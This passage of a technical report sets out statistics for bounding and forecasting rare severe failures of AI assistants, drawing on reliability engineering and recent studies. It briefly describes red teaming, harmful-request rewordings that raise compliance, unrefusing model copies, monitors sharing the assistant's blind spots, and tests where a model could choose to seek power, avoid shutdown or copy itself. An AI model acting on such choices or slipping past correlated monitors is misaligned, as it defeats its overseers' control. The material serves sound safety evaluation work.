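(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 conversations with no severe failures, the bound is 0.1%, or 10,000 severe failures a month. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain three failures on average, but there would be a 5% chance of it containing none.

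Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without deaths or complications. They state it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon with 30 operations and no complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 10%.

Halving the bound takes twice as many clean conversations. The maker would need 3 million clean conversations to show that severe failures occur at most 10 times a month, and 30 million, or three months of traffic, to show that they occur at most once a month.

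### One or two failures

If a test of *n* trials produces *k* failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%. For small rates, the bound is about 4.7/*n* for one failure and 6.3/*n* for two.

| Failures in 3,000 conversations | 95% upper bound | Severe failures a month | Conversations needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
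| 0 | 0.10% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 15,800 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 21,000 | 6,300 |

The last column applies only if the maker chose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans on 3,000 conversations, finds one failure, and continues to 4,700 in the hope of finding no more. If the true rate is 0.1%, a maker that does this has two chances to pass, and it will wrongly claim a lower rate about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

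Fixing the failure and keeping the old count is worse. A repair can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the only way to become confident it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining can change a language model's behavior on any input, so the 2,999 clean conversations are evidence about the old model, which the maker no longer plans to release.

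### Dependent trials

The rule of three fails if the conversations resemble one another. Suppose the maker wrote 300 scenarios and phrased each one ten ways. With a correlation of 0.1 between phrasings of the same scenario, the design effect is 1.9, and dividing the sample size by it raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.19%. Kaur calls this only an approximation, because the design effect describes variance, and recommends modelling the dependence directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. That gives a bound of 0.14%. If all ten phrasings always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 300 trials and the bound would be 1%, or 100,000 severe failures a month.

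Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Anthropic sampled five responses from its model Claude 2 to each of 328 harmful prompts, and reported in 2023 that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of the prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts, but nobody can calculate the share of responses, because Anthropic didn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

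### The limits found in reliability engineering

Engineers reached the limits of clean tests decades ago, with software that flies aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), took as their example a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours,

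or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, a 95% bound at the required level would take three times as much testing, all of it without a failure.

Their calculation gives a shorter wait for software that can run much faster in a test than in use. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this case, because a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. Even so, bounding a failure rate at one in a billion conversations would take 3 billion conversations without a failure, which is 25 years of the assistant's traffic.

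Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion.

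Since then, much larger fleets have shortened these times. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about seven years. But much of this driving was commercial service, so gathering the evidence exposed the public to the risk being measured.

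The same arithmetic applies to the assistant. If severe failures occur in one in 10,000 conversations, the maker would have to read about 960,000 conversations to find 96 failures and estimate the rate to within 20%.

Combining several imperfect safeguards may not get around the limit, because their failures can be correlated. If three versions of a program vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

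The assistant's maker could make this mistake with a monitor that blocks dangerous replies. If the assistant's rate of severe failures is at most 0.1% and the monitor misses 1% of them on average, multiplying the two rates suggests that at most 100 get through each month. But if the monitor is also an AI model and misses the same warning signs as the assistant, as many as 10,000 could get through. To find out, the maker would have to test the monitor on the assistant's own severe failures, but the maker has no examples of these.

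Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the more important doubts are therefore now about the test equipment and the judge of correct output. Suppose the assistant's maker tests 3 million conversations with an automatic grader that catches 80% of severe failures. If the grader flags nothing, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 3/(0.8 × 3 million), or 1.25 per million, compared with 1 per million for a grader that catches every failure. But if the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations, people will have to read about 3,000 of them before anyone can say that the test found no severe failures.

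Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers have attributed to them. They think the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible.

### Adding prior evidence

A 95% bound does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below it. To state such a probability, the maker has to say what it believed about the rate before the test. Bayesian statistics represents this belief as a *prior*, a distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test data to get a *posterior*.

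The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. It represents roughly what someone would know after seeing *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* more trials without a failure, the parameters become *a* and *b* + *n*.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. They then suppose that a doctor expected about the same risk as with the old agent and was 95% sure it was below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

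The assistant's 3,000 clean conversations show how much the prior matters. The first two priors in the table are standard ways of representing ignorance. The other two each have a mean of 0.02%, which might be an earlier version's failure rate.

| Prior | *a* | *b* | 95% upper bound after the test | Severe failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.100% | 10,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.064% | 6,400 |
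| Earlier version, strong | 1 | 4,999 | 0.037% | 3,700 |
| Earlier version, weak | 0.1 | 499.9 | 0.017% | 1,700 |

The weak prior has a tenth of the weight of the strong one but gives a bound less than half as high. It places most of its probability on rates very close to zero and the rest on much higher rates, which a test with no failures largely rules out. A maker could therefore get a flatteringly low bound by choosing a prior that looks modest. Winkler and colleagues found that even the standard "ignorant" priors give different results when there are no failures, so none of them is neutral.

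They also argue against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Fryback, Smith and Winkler studied a screening test whose first positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives, was for Smith's newborn daughter. Using the rule of three for the false-alarm rate gave a chance below 2% that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave about 5%. The assistant's maker would make the same mistake if it dismissed a real alarm because it had assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for its monitor.

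Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test adds little to a prior. An engineer who starts with one version of complete ignorance and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. With the uniform prior, the assistant also has an even chance of completing another 3,000 conversations without a failure, but only a 0.03% chance of completing a month without one.

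They then ask what an engineer must have believed before the test in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can defend a complete prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, helped develop an alternative called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the part of the prior they can justify, such as "I am 50% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.01%". The method then finds the least favorable prior that fits this statement and reports the confidence that remains after the test.

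Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *ε*, and let *p* be the higher rate that the maker wants to rule out. In the least favorable prior, the rate is exactly *ε* with probability *θ*, and just above *p* otherwise. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / ( *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ ).

With *ε* = 0.01%, *p* = 0.1% and 3,000 clean conversations, an assessor who starts with 50% confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε* ends with at least 94% confidence that it is at most *p*. Starting with 10% confidence leads to at least 62%. The result depends on the prior only through this starting confidence, a single number that others can challenge. If the starting confidence is zero, the guaranteed final confidence is also zero. Clean tests also cannot raise the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most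 *ε* itself, because the least favorable prior can place the remaining probability just above *ε*.

The maker could base *θ* on its record with earlier versions. For a process that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini, again starting from ignorance, put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If live use had shown that all six earlier versions had failure rates below 0.01%, *θ* would be 7/8, and the final confidence would be 99%. They warn that this formula is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". This is a reason to distrust a high *θ* that rests on analysis alone.

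### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur's calculation avoids choosing a prior by comparing two possible rates directly. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the higher rate is true, divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. For *n* clean prompts, it is

( (1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate) )ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, and compares each rate with half that rate.

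| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Chance of the higher rate, if 50% before | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

If a company claims to have halved a harm rate of 1%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures can support the claim. If the original rate was 0.1%, the same result barely changes the odds that the claim is true, because a model that still had that rate would pass the test 59% of the time. Whatever the original rate was, the result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the current rate, at 95% confidence.

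The ratio compares only the two rates chosen. If the failure rate were 0.5%, a run of 520 with no failures would have only a 7% chance, so the result in the first row suggests that the true rate is lower than both.

A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two candidate failure rates. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 favors the lower rate, because a rate of 1% should have produced about five. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favors the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean run would be for the lower rate. One failure and a clean run are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower is half that.

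Kaur also derives the required ratio from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The ratio must then be 0.01 or lower. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% in favor of 0.5% at that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% in favor of 0.005% takes 92,097.

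These figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the grader stays fixed. A stricter grader that also flags borderline replies would find more failures, so a clean result from it would be stronger evidence, but about a wider class of failures. If the maker relaxes the grading rule halfway through the test, the two halves measure different rates and their counts cannot be combined.

The calculation also covers *red teaming*, in which people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the ratio of the probability of that result for an unsafe model to that for a safe one is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. A campaign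 that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones gives a ratio of only 0.67 when it fails. Developers therefore need to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. They must also count the whole campaign as one trial, because an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last reply is not making independent attempts.

### The population that the bound covers

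A bound on the failure rate applies only to the population the trials were sampled from, no matter how many trials pass without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, where the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in a different one.

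If the assistant's 3,000 clean conversations had all been requests for summaries, the bound of 0.1% would apply only to summaries. Summaries are a fifth of the assistant's use, and the test would not rule out failures in all the rest, so the upper bound for all conversations would be 80.02%. Extending the 0.1% bound to other uses requires an assumption about how they relate to summaries, which a clean test does not provide.

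Even a random sample of all conversations can miss a small group with a very high failure rate, as with the questions about drug doses. Suppose medical emergencies make up 0.05% of the assistant's conversations, or 5,000 a month. The assistant could give dangerous advice in every emergency and still have an overall failure rate of 0.05%, half the upper bound.

If the maker instead tested 3,000 emergency conversations and found no failures, the bound would be 0.1% of emergencies, or five a month. This bound would not cover severe failures in other conversations, and it would hold only if the emergencies in the test were a fair sample of the ones users bring.

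## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

The assistant could still produce up to 10,000 severe failures a month even after a test of 3,000 conversations found none. Manufacturers face a similar problem when they have only months to test a part that should last for decades. They heat or overload the part so that it fails early, then use the result to calculate how long it would last in normal use. Several research groups have tried something like this with language models.

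### Accelerated life testing

Heat is a common way to speed up failure, because many parts fail through slow chemical change. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, explain how engineers convert the results with Arrhenius's law for the rate of a chemical reaction:

rate = *γ* exp(−*E*/*kT*).

*T* is the temperature in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *γ* depends on the material, and *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy that the reaction needs to start. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the *acceleration factor*:

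exp( *E* × (11,605/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 11,605/*T*<sub>test</sub>) ), with *E* in electronvolts.

One of their examples is a glued electrical component that runs at 50 °C and is tested in an oven at 120 °C. With an activation energy of 0.5, the factor is 24.5, so if half the components fail within 1,000 hours in the oven, half should fail within 24,500 hours, or 2.8 years, in normal use. But experience with this product narrowed the activation energy only to between 0.4 and 0.6. That gives a factor between 12.9 and 46.4, so the time by which half should fail is between 1.5 and 5.3 years.

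The conversion works only if heat produces the same failures as normal use, just sooner. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, warns that each failure mechanism has its own acceleration factor. Between 25 °C and 125 °C, the factor is 133 for an activation energy of 0.5 eV and 17,597 for an activation energy of 1 eV. Suppose the mechanism with the higher energy causes 90% of failures at 125 °C. It would cause only 6% at 25 °C, because it slows down much more than the other mechanism. An engineer who applied its factor to every failure would predict a failure rate 14 times too low.

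Escobar and Meeker also describe tests used only to find weaknesses. Engineers stress a product until something breaks, study the cause and decide whether it could occur in normal use. Predicting a failure rate from such a test is very risky. One company spent heavily on removing a failure that would never have happened outside the laboratory.

Testing a model on difficult prompts usually resembles this search for weaknesses. Suppose 4% of difficult medical prompts produce a severe failure in the assistant. If difficulty raises the failure rate by a factor of 100, the assistant will have 4,000 severe failures a month in ordinary use. If the factor is 10,000, it will have 40. No known law gives the factor, since difficulty has no unit of measurement as temperature does, and a trick prompt may cause failures by a mechanism that ordinary requests never trigger. When OpenAI fitted lines to predict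 failure rates in real use from difficult prompts, the predictions were also less accurate than those from replaying conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for other things they can increase in measured steps, such as the number of queries or how much they weaken a model's safety training.

### Forecasting the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a large set. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 100 times in a row may still get a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, so this probability is informative even when a test finds no failures.

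They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which spreads out very small probabilities. One in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5 and 50% becomes 0.4. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative.

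They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which they then convert back to a probability:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a* and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws from one distribution approaches one of three types of distribution. The Gumbel type arises when the tail thins out at a roughly exponential rate, and an exactly exponential tail gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores are of the Gumbel type. The theory describes what happens as samples grow without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that ten scores from a particular test lie far enough into the tail.

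The assistant handles 5,000 medical emergencies a month, and its maker could apply this method to them. Suppose the maker collects 1,000 emergency questions and samples many replies to each. One question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a dangerously reassuring reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. For simplicity, the line can go through these two points instead of ten. The value of −log *p* is 6.9 at the first point and 4.6 at the second, so along the line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions divides it by 1.5.

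| Number of questions | −log *p* | Forecast for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% |

In 100,000 emergencies, or 20 months of use, the maker should expect at least one question that would get a dangerous reply about 13% of the times it was asked. This forecast is sensitive to the highest score in the test, which is the second point. If that score were 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would be 4%, and if it were 2%, the forecast would be 29%.

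The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all questions, not the highest one. On this line, the riskiest 1% of questions would produce about five dangerous replies in 100,000 emergencies. About half of those replies would come from the riskiest 0.1% of questions, and a test of 1,000 questions contains about one of these. The line covers only the tail, so the maker would have to estimate separately how many dangerous replies the other 99% would produce.

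### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply, or 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*.

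In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models for harmful chemical or biological information. In another set, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The tests had 100 to 1,000 queries, and most forecasts covered 10,000 to 90,000, though forecasts of aggregate risk covered up to 500,000. They compared the tail line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means off by a factor of 10.

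| | Tail line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behavior frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Most forecasts were much closer, and 72% of the worst-query forecasts for harmful information were within a factor of 10. Some others must therefore have been very far off. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, puts the share within a factor of 10 at 86%, but that figure applies only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts from the tail line were too low in 34% of cases, and those from the bell curve were too low in 72%.

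An error in powers of ten is the logarithm of the multiplicative error, so it has the same weaknesses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and can penalize underestimates more heavily.

For most of the harmful-information forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific sentence, which they could compute without sampling. Because users can get the same information in many wordings, they also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

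These results cover extrapolation by up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test conversations to the assistant's 10 million a month would require four. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method works when what people ask changes.

### Estimating the probability of a rare reply

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for every query, and estimating these by direct sampling takes a lot of compute. Estimating a probability of 0.1% to within 20% takes about 96,000 replies to a single query. Researchers proposed several methods in 2026 that use less compute.

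*Importance sampling* draws replies from a model that fails more often and corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make a less safe copy of a model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state while it writes. If *x*ᵢ is one of *k* replies from this copy, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 when the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

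(1/*k*) Σ ( *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ) ) *h*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of that reply under the original model and the copy. This is the same calculation as reweighting test documents to match users' documents, except that the models supply both probabilities exactly. It has the role of Arrhenius's law here, and it holds by mathematics instead of depending on an approximate physical relationship.

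For example, suppose the steered copy writes 50 harmful replies in 500 samples, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

In practice, the weights vary, and Angell and colleagues keep a few large ones from dominating the estimate by blending the copy with the original model or by switching back to the original after the first few words. They tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests and matched the results of direct sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and any mistakes the grader makes affect the estimate. The researchers tested it only on single replies from models that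 don't reason before answering.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and use its internal representations to judge which unfinished replies look more likely to end in the rare event, regularly shifting effort toward those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives on safety-related tasks.

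Physicists have long studied rare events such as sudden changes of state in a material, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt their methods. They choose a numerical measure *φ* of each text and give extreme values more weight:

*p*<sub>λ</sub>(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(−*λφ*(*x*)) / *Z*(*λ*).

Here *λ* sets the strength and direction of the bias, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To sample from this distribution, they cut a text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors extreme values. They repeat this while increasing *λ* in steps, then combine the samples from all the steps and remove the known bias.

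Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and one of their measures was how hard a story is to read. With about 400 million tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. According to the conference's lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Doubling the length of the run changed some of the lowest probability estimates by nearly their own size, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

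This method needs no access to the model's weights, but it does need a measure that changes smoothly. Readability changes smoothly, so the sampler can move toward harder texts one step at a time. A label of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" can't guide the sampler until it happens to find a dangerous reply, so the assistant's maker would first need a graded measure of how close a reply comes to dangerous advice.

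### Thirty times fewer samples

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri come closest to an accelerated life test. They take the model Qwen 3 4B and a copy without its tendency to refuse, and blend the scores that the two give to each possible next word. The blend is all copy at *α* = 0 and all original at *α* = 1, so lowering *α* makes failures more common, as raising the temperature does in a life test. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate for blends that comply less than half the time, and extend the line to *α* = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

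If a blend complied 20% of the time at *α* = 0.5 and 2% at *α* = 0.7, the rate would fall tenfold for each 0.2 increase in *α*. The forecast for the original model (*α* = 1) would be 2% × 10<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 0.06%.

The up to 30-fold reduction in replies applies to sorting prompts, not to estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and asked which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method separated those prompts from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. A method could separate them perfectly and still estimate every rate at a tenth of its true value. Their method also did better than importance sampling, but the importance sampling they tested drew directly from the unrefusing copy, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use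 to control the weights.

The method requires a less safe version of the model. Pernice and Aranguri found the straight line empirically, without a theory to explain it, and they note that it may not hold elsewhere. Escobar and Meeker give the same warning about fitted curves in engineering, which can match all the available data and still produce nonsense when extrapolated.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

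If a model's risk scores don't follow a straight line, a developer can look for a better curve or change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took the second approach in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They first worked out why forecasts from the tail line go wrong. Chance in which queries are in the test usually makes the forecast slightly too high. A curve in the tail can push it either way. If the test lacks a rare kind of query that users will send, the forecast is too low.

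During training, the researchers repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, and forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one. They then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, so they blocked the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score. In an earlier version of the experiment without this block, the forecast error fell, but the highest chance of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%.

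One of their tests was a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared error from 3.08 to 0.070 on a scale of powers of ten, so the typical forecast was off by a factor of less than 2 instead of about 57. Ordinary safety training on the same tasks, which lowered the risk without regard to the forecast, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold and ordinary training 15-fold. The new training did better only when the researchers also corrected both forecasts afterwards (52-fold against 26-fold).

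The method needs a large set of scored tasks for training, so it makes sense for a developer who will need many forecasts later. Schwarzer and Niekum used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their risk score in the password game covered only the first word fragment of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

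### When rare failures have a different cause

These forecasts from a fitted line assume that unseen failures belong to the same tail as the observed ones. Dorman and colleagues' stories suggest that this assumption fails in at least one case. Among ordinary stories, those that were harder to read tended to be slightly less probable. But the most unreadable stories repeated the same syllable dozens of times in a row, and the model assigned them quite high probability. Longer words and sentences also make a text harder to read, but these extremes came from repetition, which a curve fitted to ordinary stories would not have revealed. The researchers found them because their method produces examples of rare texts, which a fitted line doesn't.

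Extrapolation can also fail on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

A separate mechanism can have a large effect, as in the emergency questions. Suppose one question in 20,000 includes pasted readings from a heart monitor, and the assistant misreads them and gives a dangerous reply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of containing none of these, so the line would still predict a 13% chance of a dangerous reply for the worst question in 100,000. In fact, about five of those 100,000 questions would each have a 90% chance of a dangerous reply. They would add four or five failures, about as many as the line predicts for the riskiest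 1% of questions.

A new tool can make previously impossible failures possible. If the maker later lets the assistant manage medical appointments, it could cancel one by mistake. Before the change, the elicitation probability of that failure was exactly zero for every query, so no number of earlier tests could have revealed a trend to extrapolate.

The queries can also change while the model stays the same. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. They also found that estimates from 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so most of the unseen requests closely resembled tested ones. The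 unseen set was also little more than twice the size of the tested set.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a larger change in the password game. Each test set contained 44 prompts from the mildest family of attacks, none of which had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing the password. Each deployment set had 891 prompts from four other families, including four prompts that the researchers had optimized against the model. The mean squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 5,000 instead of 57. Of the 70 forecasts, 67 were too low.

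When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model with the same division of families, the squared error fell to 0.455, which corresponds to an error of a factor of about 5. But the training included examples of the prompts that would appear later, so the result shows only that a developer can prepare for a change it expects. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

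Following NIST's advice to analyze each failure mechanism separately, the maker could sort dangerous replies by cause, such as misread numbers or missed warning signs, and fit a line to each. Before relying on a line, it could make a forecast from 1,000 of its 200,000 replayed conversations and check it against the other 199,000. This would probably reveal a curved tail. The replay has a 95% chance of including any given kind of conversation that makes up at least one in 67,000, but a rarer kind could occur up to 150 times a month without appearing in it.

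## Cases where test rates and rates in use came apart

The maker's forecasts of rare failures assume that failures in use will resemble those in the test. In several published cases, a test result or a vendor's claim did not match how the system performed elsewhere. There were four main causes: the inputs differed, the grader missed something that mattered, the outcome also depended on how a person used the model, or the model ran in a different environment. Only the cases under "Different inputs" include measurements from real use. Most of the others compare a test with a more realistic test.

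### Different inputs

OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts greatly overstate how often its models misbehave. Williams and colleagues showed how large the difference is by measuring the same kinds of content in real ChatGPT use. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4.

| | Difficult prompts | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
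| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

Taking 16.9% as the rate in use would have overestimated violent content more than a thousandfold. In the last two categories, the test rates were underestimates. GPT-5.4 produced no extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, but a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 replies would mean 460 cases in 10 million.

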